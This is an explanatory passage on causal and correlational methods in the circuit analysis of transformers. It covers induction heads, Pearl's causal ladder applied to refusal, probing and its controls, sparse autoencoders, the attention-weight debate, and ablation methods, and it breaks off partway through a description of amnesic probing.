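# Causal and correlational methods in the circuit analysis of transformers

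## Circuits, observations and interventions

Circuit analysis is the attempt to explain a behaviour of a neural network by finding the parts that produce it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained networks. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the kind behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can record the numbers that a transformer computes while it processes a text, and look for correlations. They can also overwrite some of those numbers during the computation and see how this affects the output. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from correlations alone.

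### What a transformer computes

A transformer language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it.

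Each layer makes two additions. With x for the content of the stream:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attn is the sum of several attention heads, which run in parallel and which alone move information between positions. For position i, a head gives each position j up to and including i a weight a(i, j). The weights sum to one, and the head's output is

Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · V · O

where V and O are matrices that the network acquired in training. The weight depends on how well a "query" vector computed at position i matches a "key" vector computed at position j. When a(i, j) is large, researchers say that the head attends from i to j. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each position separately: it expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Current models also rescale the stream before each of these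 steps, but for a fixed input the rescaling is close to a simple linear adjustment, and most analyses leave it out of the equations.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix U turns the stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. Everything in the stream got there by addition, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a plain sum:

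logits = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · U

A recorded run therefore shows how much a given head directly added to the score of a given token. But the head's output is also part of the input to every later layer, and the sum doesn't show what those layers would have computed without it.

### A circuit of two heads

A graph of this computation has a node for each component and an arrow wherever the output of one component enters the computation of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph (some of the nodes and arrows) that a researcher proposes is responsible for a certain behaviour.

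The usual small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Tamsin Okafor" and later "Tamsin" again, and treat each word as one token. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and so adds a trace of "Tamsin" to the residual stream at "Okafor". At the second "Tamsin", a head in the second layer computes a query that matches this trace. It attends to "Okafor" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Okafor" as the next token. For any pair of tokens A B, the circuit raises the logit of B when A appears again. It needs two layers because the second head's match depends on what the first head has written. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports the same two-step matching in a two-layer transformer with MLPs,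 as one of four sparse circuits.

A proposed circuit is a causal claim, and the evidence for such claims varies a good deal. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them gets longer, in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as "medium" and correlational in large models, where they warned that it could be confounded.

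### Recording a value and setting it

In an observational study, researchers run the network on many inputs, record an activation h and the output y, and examine how the two vary together. In an intervention, they run the network until it has computed h, replace that value with another value h′, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Researchers write this as do(h := h′), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework for causal inference most of this literature uses.

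p(y | h = h′) is the distribution of outputs among the runs in which h happened to equal h′, whereas p(y | do(h := h′)) is the distribution when the experimenter sets h to h′ on every run. Ordinary probability does not express this difference. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes an intervention as deleting the arrows that lead into h, because h no longer depends on anything upstream, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The new value h′ may be zero, an average over many inputs, or (in activation patching) the value the same component took on another prompt.

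This practice rests on a philosophical account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Earlier philosophical versions gave human action a central role. Interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, requires only a possible manipulation, by a human or anything else. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner summarise it as the claim that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. The relation is asymmetric, so within a single pass through a transformer, overwriting an early activation can change a later one, but not the reverse.

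This criterion is easy to meet inside a network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, so the resulting causal map just reproduces the architecture. Saying "this head influences the output" is therefore almost uninformative. A causal claim worth testing has to specify the replacement value, the prompts, the output measure and the size of the change.

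### Three rungs, and a model that refuses

Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on the rung above. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request.

On the association rung, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then test whether the representation h at some layer predicts the label y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). They often do this by training a small classifier, called a probe. If the prediction succeeds, they can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there.

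On the rung of intervention, researchers overwrite h and compare p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). Barez and colleagues similarly caution that the well-known finding that a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusal leaves open whether other, unidentified structures also contribute to it.

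A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced the activation h₀ and the harmful answer y₀, one can ask what value of h would have led to a refusal on the same prompt. A correct answer applies only to that run unless there is also a model of how the variables depend on each other. Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, set the variable, and compute the consequence with the background unchanged. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step, while *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes ablations meant to carry out all three, so the status of counterfactual claims remains open.

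### A predictor that does nothing

The gap between association and intervention persists even when the prediction is perfect, and three variables are enough to show it. Let c be an early activation that equals 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful and 0 if it does not. Let a be a later activation. Let y be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying, so that the model refuses when y is positive. Now compare two networks:

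Network 1: a := 2c and y := 6c − 3

Network 2: a := 2c and y := 3a − 3

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, recorded | a = 2, y = 3 | a = 2, y = 3 |
| Harmless prompt, recorded | a = 0, y = −3 | a = 0, y = −3 |
| Harmful prompt, do(a := 0) | y = 3 | y = −3 |
| Harmless prompt, do(a := 2) | y = −3 | y = 3 |

In both networks, a predicts refusal without error, so recordings of a and y cannot distinguish the networks, no matter how many we collect. Setting a to zero on one harmful prompt reveals the difference. Network 2 stops refusing because its output depends on a. Network 1 still refuses because c drives both a and y, and a has no effect on y. Statisticians call a variable like c a common cause or confounder.

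Recording c as well would not help, because c, a and y always change together in both networks. Data in which a sometimes varied independently of c would help, but a deterministic network in which a is a function of c produces such data only if someone intervenes.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information in a transformer's residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. Every later component can therefore read what an early component wrote, and many later activations may reflect that information without passing anything on to the output.

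Olsson and colleagues warned of the same problem on the scale of a whole training run. Across dozens of models, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply in the same narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. But something else that developed in that window could have caused the improvement. So they changed the architecture in a way that shifted the window, and found that the heads and the improvement shifted together. That makes coincidence unlikely, though a third structure that shifts along with the heads would also fit the result. In the small models, they could test the heads' role more directly by removing them.

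### Why a network is a good patient

Medicine has no such direct test. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* uses the example of Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment and one year with a new surgery. Her doctors can observe only one of these outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and commonly cite Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) for it. A drug trial works around the problem by comparing averages over groups of patients, which leaves the effect on any one patient unknown.

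*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that, for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, every activation in a transformer and its output are fully determined. A researcher can therefore run a prompt once unchanged and once with one activation overwritten, and the difference between the two outputs is the effect of that intervention on that prompt. Chance comes in only when researchers choose which prompts and interventions to try, so they still need a sample to draw general conclusions.

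Interpretability researchers have two further advantages. First, they can read the causal diagram from the model's code, whereas epidemiologists have to argue for each arrow in theirs. *The Hydra Effect* says that "the compute graph is the causal graph", and adds that this is not a claim that networks learn causal models of their training data. Second, researchers can set any head, neuron or direction, at any token, to any value.

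However, knowing the graph is not enough to explain what the model does. Millière and Buckner note that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single composite function, but that the formula would explain nothing about the model's behaviour in a specific context. It would not show which of the graph's many arrows matter for a given behaviour, or what the numbers passing along them represent.

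### The thesis and its critics

Millière and Buckner conclude that finding out how information inside a network drives its predictions requires intervening on the network. The general thesis is that observation can show what information a network contains, but only intervention can show what information it uses. The example of the two networks strongly supports the claim that observation is not enough, because a perfect predictor can have no causal effect, and recordings alone may never reveal this.

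It is less certain that interventions show what a network uses. Joshi and colleagues note that overwriting an activation also changes how the rest of the network processes it, so the measured effect may reflect where the replacement value came from or how strongly the experimenter applied it. Barez and colleagues object that a pathway that passes a causal test may be one of several that produce the behaviour together, and that finding it takes a lot of computation and researchers' time. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

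Other critics doubt that the distinction should matter so much in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks, a test that a purely observational method can pass. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the real goal.

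A pilot study examined how researchers worded 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, which the study attributed to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results. The mismatches included probing results described in causal language and activation patching results described as "the" circuit, which implies that there is only one.

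## Information a network contains and information it uses

Critics who object to causal wording for probing results rely on an argument with four premises:

1. To explain a behaviour is to say what produces it.
2. Observational methods establish association: an activation varies together with a property of the input, or with the output.
3. An activation can be associated with an output although the network makes no use of it in producing that output.
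4. An intervention can distinguish use from mere association.

Anyone who accepts all four must also accept that explaining a network's behaviour requires interventions. The two toy refusal networks showed that association without use is possible. Most of the experiments concern how common it is in trained networks.

### Causes, descriptions and gradients

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to name a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability research, argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on the purpose. Observed data are enough to show which texts make a neuron fire, or on which inputs a model tends to fail. The paper mentions a proposal by Bordt and colleagues (2025) to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of the function a network computes.

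This seems right about explanation in general, but it does little to support the claims that people in circuit analysis usually make. "This component implements this step" is a claim about what produces the output, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself points out, and a descriptive statistic can't settle it. So the premise should be narrowed to claims about mechanisms, since it holds for those and they are the ones in dispute.

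The premise that observation yields only association has a different weakness. Researchers have the network's weights as well as its activations, and from the weights and one ordinary run they can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed slightly. That is causal information, and nobody had to overwrite anything to get it. A well-known method of this type, integrated gradients, scores the i-th entry of an input x against a baseline input b (often all zeros):

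IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx + (1 − α)b) / ∂x(i) dα

F is the network's output. The integral averages the effect of a tiny increase in entry i along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) grant in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that this score has a clear causal meaning, but they object that one number per neuron gives too little information. They describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by storing 3 + 4 in one neuron and 5 + 2 in another. Both neurons get a score of 7, although they add different inputs.

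The premise therefore holds for methods that use only recorded values, such as probes, attention maps and sparse autoencoders. It does not hold for gradients, which leave the run unaltered too but also depend on the network's weights.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 6 of a language model represents the number of a sentence's subject, singular or plural. She collects a few thousand sentences and labels each one. She runs them through the model, whose weights stay frozen, and saves the vector h that layer 6 computes at a chosen position. Then she trains a small classifier on most of the saved vectors:

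predicted label = softmax(W · h + b)

Training adjusts only W and b. Finally she measures how often the classifier is right about sentences that she held back.

This is a linear probe, which can succeed only if a flat boundary in activation space separates the singular cases from the plural ones. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear hidden layers between h and the prediction, so it can also find properties that the network encodes nonlinearly.

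If the probe is right 95% of the time, h holds enough information to predict subject number. Barez and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude more. The probe may have detected a different feature that correlates with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A flexible probe may itself have computed the property from other information in h. Later layers may never use the information. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the probe may have been too weak.

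### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Any activation that still identifies the input contains, in principle, everything that can be worked out from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can therefore learn any task from such an activation. To address this, they gave each probe a second task that it could solve only by memorising.

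The real task was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences in which annotators marked every word with one of 45 tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe that does well on it has memorized which tag goes with each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks instead of transformers.

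| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones. On another task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, it did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

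The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, so some of the probes' higher accuracy there comes from memorisation.

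Other researchers soon criticised the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it must always have the same tag, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a separate test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the representation may supply some of what the task needs.

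Selectivity also depends heavily on how much the control probe has to memorise, which is why two of Geiger and colleagues' results reveal little about the network. When they gave random labels to pairs of whole phrases, the control probes scored close to chance, so selectivity was just accuracy minus a constant. For quantifiers and negation, there were only a handful of pairs, so the control probes memorised the labels easily and selectivity fell to nearly zero.

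*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations. This measure reflects how easily a probe can extract a property as well as its final accuracy. Like selectivity, it separates what the representation provides from what the probe adds, but it does not show whether the network uses the information in the representation.

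### A sum that nobody reads

Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe succeeds perfectly on information that has no effect. The input is a row of three digits, x = (i, j, k). The network has three hidden neurons with weights

W₁ = (1, 1, 0)
W₂ = (1, 1, 1)
W₃ = (0, 0, 1)

so the neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output weights are (0, 1, 0). The network multiplies the first and third neurons by zero, passes on the second, and so correctly outputs i + j + k.

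Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds as people often do, first i + j and then k. She probes the first neuron for i + j and the third for k. The probes need no training because each neuron equals the quantity she is looking for. Both probes are right on every input, so they seem to confirm her two-step algorithm.

An intervention shows that the network does not use her algorithm. On the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the first neuron holds 9. If she copies this 9 into the first neuron during the run on (1, 2, 3), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 under her algorithm. It stays at 6, and would do so whatever value she copied in, because the network does all its adding in the second neuron.

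The same paper gives some evidence that a trained transformer, and not only a contrived network like this one, can contain information it doesn't use. BERT, an early transformer, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and reached 88% accuracy on a difficult artificial dataset full of quantifiers and negations. A logical solution to this task would need an intermediate result, the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. Probes found this relation at nearly every location tested, but patching activations between examples gave the outputs that the logical algorithm predicted at only a few.

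Despite this large discrepancy, BERT may also have used the information at other locations. The patching experiments changed one location at a time and tested for one specific role, so they could have missed copies that mattered in another way or in combination.

### Properties that training never called for

A cleaner way to find unneeded information is to train the network on data in which that information can't help with the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it can't help with the task. They made two similar subsets, one with only singular subjects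 and one with only singular objects.

They trained sentence encoders on each subset, and for comparison on ordinary data cut down to the same size. Then they probed the encoders for the property on new sentences in which it did vary. The words that gave the answer away in the probe's training sentences did not recur in its test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. For one of the recurrent encoders, the probes scored as follows (chance is 50%):

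| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary data (%) | Encoder trained with the property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When training started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense for the same type of encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. These encoders therefore still encoded properties that their task did not require. In a synthetic experiment, the encoders even encoded a property that was noise with respect to the task.

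Ravichander and colleagues did not overwrite any activations, so they showed only that networks encode information the task does not require. This is slightly weaker than showing that networks encode information they do not use. The study also tested no transformers. Even so, the result refutes the idea that training removes all irrelevant information. A researcher could not have told from a probing score of 80% whether the task depended on tense.

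### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. When an analysis tests enough spots, some will correlate with anything by luck, and this one did not correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT with random weights. The authors passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested many directions in every layer for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some were significant at the usual 5% level. The authors call this the easy case, because one in twenty such tests will succeed by chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons, which demands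 stronger evidence the more tests one runs, removes the correlations.

A simple probe on the same random network also reached nontrivial accuracy in cross-validation, probably for a different reason. Different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a probe can achieve real accuracy by learning that certain words tend to occur in bad reviews, without relying on anything the network learned.

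The remedy in the paper is to compare a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. One trains the same probe on B copies of the network with freshly randomised weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies whose probe scores at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The authors tried this on three well-known types of probing result.

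For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third test concerned the claim that language models contain a map of the world, which is based on a linear probe's ability to read a place's latitude and longitude from its name. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the embeddings alone accounted for roughly 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

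The outer layers do contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the embeddings. On sentiment, a test with 1,000 sentences could not distinguish the trained BERT from random copies. This does not prove that they are equal, particularly as the trained network's advantage grew in its later layers. The random copies provide a baseline for judging how much of a probe's success to credit to training, which for sentiment was perhaps none.

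### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property that a researcher thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are a popular way around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder φ turns an activation a into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder ψ rebuilds the activation from the list. Training minimises

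‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ · ‖φ(a)‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises lists with many or large nonzero entries, with λ setting the balance. Researchers call each position in the list a feature. They look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "legal language". Often another language model writes the label, and the researchers score it by how well it predicts when the feature will be active on new text.

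Every step uses only recorded activations. The formula includes neither the network's output nor anything its later layers compute, so it can't favour features that the network uses over features that merely occur. Joshi and colleagues therefore class both the features and their labels as associational evidence. They add that many different sparse decompositions can reach similar values of the objective, and the objective doesn't identify which one matches the network's own concepts, if the network has any.

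Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found features that looked interpretable in these models too, and Joshi and colleagues cite the same work as showing that automatic labels can score highly on random structure. Presumably, as with probes that succeed on a random BERT, this happens because the text has structure and random layers preserve some of it.

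A good label therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept, let alone that it computes with it, though the label may still accurately describe when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues see such failures as a reason to evaluate and constrain sparse autoencoders better, not to discard them.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights seem to show more directly what a network uses. They can be drawn as lines between words, and they are part of the network's computation, unlike a probe, which is added afterwards. Many early papers presented them as explanations of a model's predictions.

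Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. They argued that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and found mostly weak agreement. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for a very different set, while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and the prediction often hardly changed.

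Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a prediction may have more than one explanation, so finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer does not rule out the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each example, detached from any model that would compute them. So they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently, which proved harder than adjusting weights example by example. They also froze the attention at equal weights for every word. On some of the datasets this barely hurt performance, so not much could be learned about attention from those datasets either way. When they used the learned weights in a simpler network that processed each word without its context, the network's predictions improved, so the weights did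 carry information about which words matter for the task.

Together, the two papers show that the size of an attention weight does not measure its effect on the output, but that learned weights are not arbitrary, at least on tasks where attention is needed. The evidence in both papers came from changing the weights or retraining the model, not from looking at attention maps.

There are two further reasons to interpret attention weights in transformers cautiously. A head's weight on position j scales the vector x(j) · V · O, so if that vector is near zero, position j contributes almost nothing even with a weight of 0.9. After the first layer, x(j) also represents more than the word at position j, because earlier heads have added information from other positions.

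### What a probe does establish

Much of this criticism comes from people who use probes. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, reviewed probing classifiers in 2022. Later papers cite the review for its warning that high accuracy does not imply causal relevance and its advice to limit the probe's capacity. Together, these points suggest that probes can support the modest claim that a property is present in the activation and available.

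If a linear probe can read a property from the residual stream, that information is available to the next layer in a fairly exact sense, because attention heads and MLP layers also begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix. The layer may not use the information. But a network can't use information at a point where it has none, so probing is a sensible way to narrow a search. Barez and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property, and for checking whether a model has retained sensitive information. They advise against using a low score to argue that a property is absent.

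The controls have also improved. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Given an activation from the model's written-out reasoning, the probes predict whether patching it into another run will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 of the real probes reported in the main text beat their controls in AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking), by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. A control that gave each word a random tag would not have addressed the position shortcut. Because the labels came from interventions, the probes predict a causal effect,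 but their success doesn't show that the model relies on the direction they found.

### Whether an intervention can tell the difference

The case for causal methods depends on the remaining premise, that intervening distinguishes use from association. The main difficulty with this premise is overdetermination, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes copy it, A := X and B := X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1.

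Suppose a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0. B still equals X, so Y still equals X on every input. The same happens if she ablates B. If she treats "no effect" as "not used", she will conclude that the network uses neither node, although its output depends entirely on these two nodes. This test cannot distinguish A from the idle neuron in the adding network.

Another intervention distinguishes the two cases. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, whereas no value of the idle neuron changes the sum. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

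So the premise is true only if it means that *some* intervention will separate use from association, not that any given one will. The right intervention is obvious in the example, but it is harder to find in a large network, where one pathway may back up another only in certain contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding the right set of interventions as an open problem. Causal methods, too, have produced plausible explanations of random networks. A positive result is also stronger evidence than a negative one. If overwriting an activation changes the output, the output depends on that activation under the conditions of the test. If the output stays the same, the network may not use the activation, or it may have a substitute. Barez and colleagues give the same caution about amnesic probing, which erases what a probe has found and checks whether the behaviour suffers.

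## Removing a component or a property

An old causal test of a complicated system is to remove a part and see what stops working. Neurologists infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. Experimenters make such lesions deliberately in animals, and geneticists knock out a gene to learn what it was needed for. Optogenetics is more precise, because researchers genetically modify chosen neurons so that light activates them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists optogenetics as a technique for studying brains, alongside activation patching for language models.

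Researchers call the removal of part of an artificial network ablation. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers in the 1980s mostly disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually as the damage grew, as it does in brains. This "graceful degradation" helps a damaged system keep working, but it also makes the system harder to study, because removing a single part may barely affect performance.

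### Units that respond to one class

A unit that is active only for pictures of cats looks as if it must matter for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and m₂ its average activity on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. Then they set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

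If the networks relied mostly on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

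In ablation experiments, a unit's selectivity did not predict its causal role, but later work narrowed this conclusion. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that Amjad and colleagues got the same result when they removed one unit at a time, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that units may therefore be redundant, which makes single ablations hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that most units contribute to a few classes, which an average over all classes hides. It also removed random directions in activation space as a baseline, and these were less specialised than the units.

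Ablation also tests only a finished network, which was trained with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed selective units to learn. To study that, Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs (passes through the training data) impairs learning. A unit whose removal has little effect on the finished network may therefore have been useful earlier in training.

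### The Donkey Kong transistor

An ablation can also mislead when its effect is large. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. In an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

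Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all of them. Removing one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two of the games. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong might be called a Donkey Kong transistor.

The game doesn't start without that transistor, so the causal finding is correct. But it is wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", because it belongs to something like an adder, which unrelated programs use too. Whether its loss affects a particular game depends on which operations that game needs. Jonas and Kording therefore doubt that such findings would carry over to other games. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the experiment could have isolated a single function, for instance by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation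 at every step.

If removing a head ruins the model's answers to questions about capital cities, the head is necessary for those answers under the conditions tested. To justify calling it a "capital city head", one would also need to know what it does on other prompts and what it computes.

### What to put in the gap

There is no neutral way to remove an activation, because the later layers need some number as input. Write a(x) for a component's activation on the prompt x. The usual choices are:

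- Zero ablation sets a := 0.
- Mean ablation sets a to the average of a(x′) over many prompts x′.
- Resample ablation sets a := a(x′) for one other prompt x′ drawn at random, and researchers usually average the result over several draws.

Suppose a head writes a single number, 9 when the subject of the sentence is plural and 5 when it is singular. Both cases are equally common, so the mean is 7. Suppose the later layers turn this number into a score for the plural form of the verb:

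y = a + max(0, a − 6)

The score is 12 on a plural prompt and 5 on a singular one. Removing the head changes it as follows:

| Ablation | Change on a plural prompt | Change on a singular prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −12 | −5 |
| Mean | −4 | +3 |
| Resample (average) | −3.5 | +3.5 |

On the singular prompt, zero ablation and mean ablation even give effects in opposite directions. Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including the 5 it writes on every prompt, so the head appears to support the plural verb. Mean ablation removes only the part that depends on the prompt, so the head appears to suppress the plural verb. Mean ablation is more useful for a researcher who wants to know what the head's information about number does.

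Mean ablation is also flawed, because it inserts a 7, which this head never produces. Resample ablation inserts only values the head does produce, although they may not fit the rest of the run. It is also noisy. On the plural prompt, a single draw changes the score by either 0 or −7. *The Hydra Effect* used replacement values from 15 other prompts and still found that the effect varied a lot between them.

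None of the three ablation methods is always the mildest. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation damaged their photograph classifier more than zero ablation, perhaps because its units already output zero on many inputs. In transformers, zeroing a head's output can disrupt the model more than mean ablation does, because it changes the overall size of the residual stream.

### Erasing a property

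Removing components is a poor way to find out whether a network uses a property such as part of speech. Networks usually spread a property over many neurons, and each neuron encodes a little of many properties, so deleting one neuron removes part of several properties without removing any of them completely.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed directions in activation space instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

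1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation h.
2. Delete from every activation the part that the probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, the new activation is h − (w · h)w.
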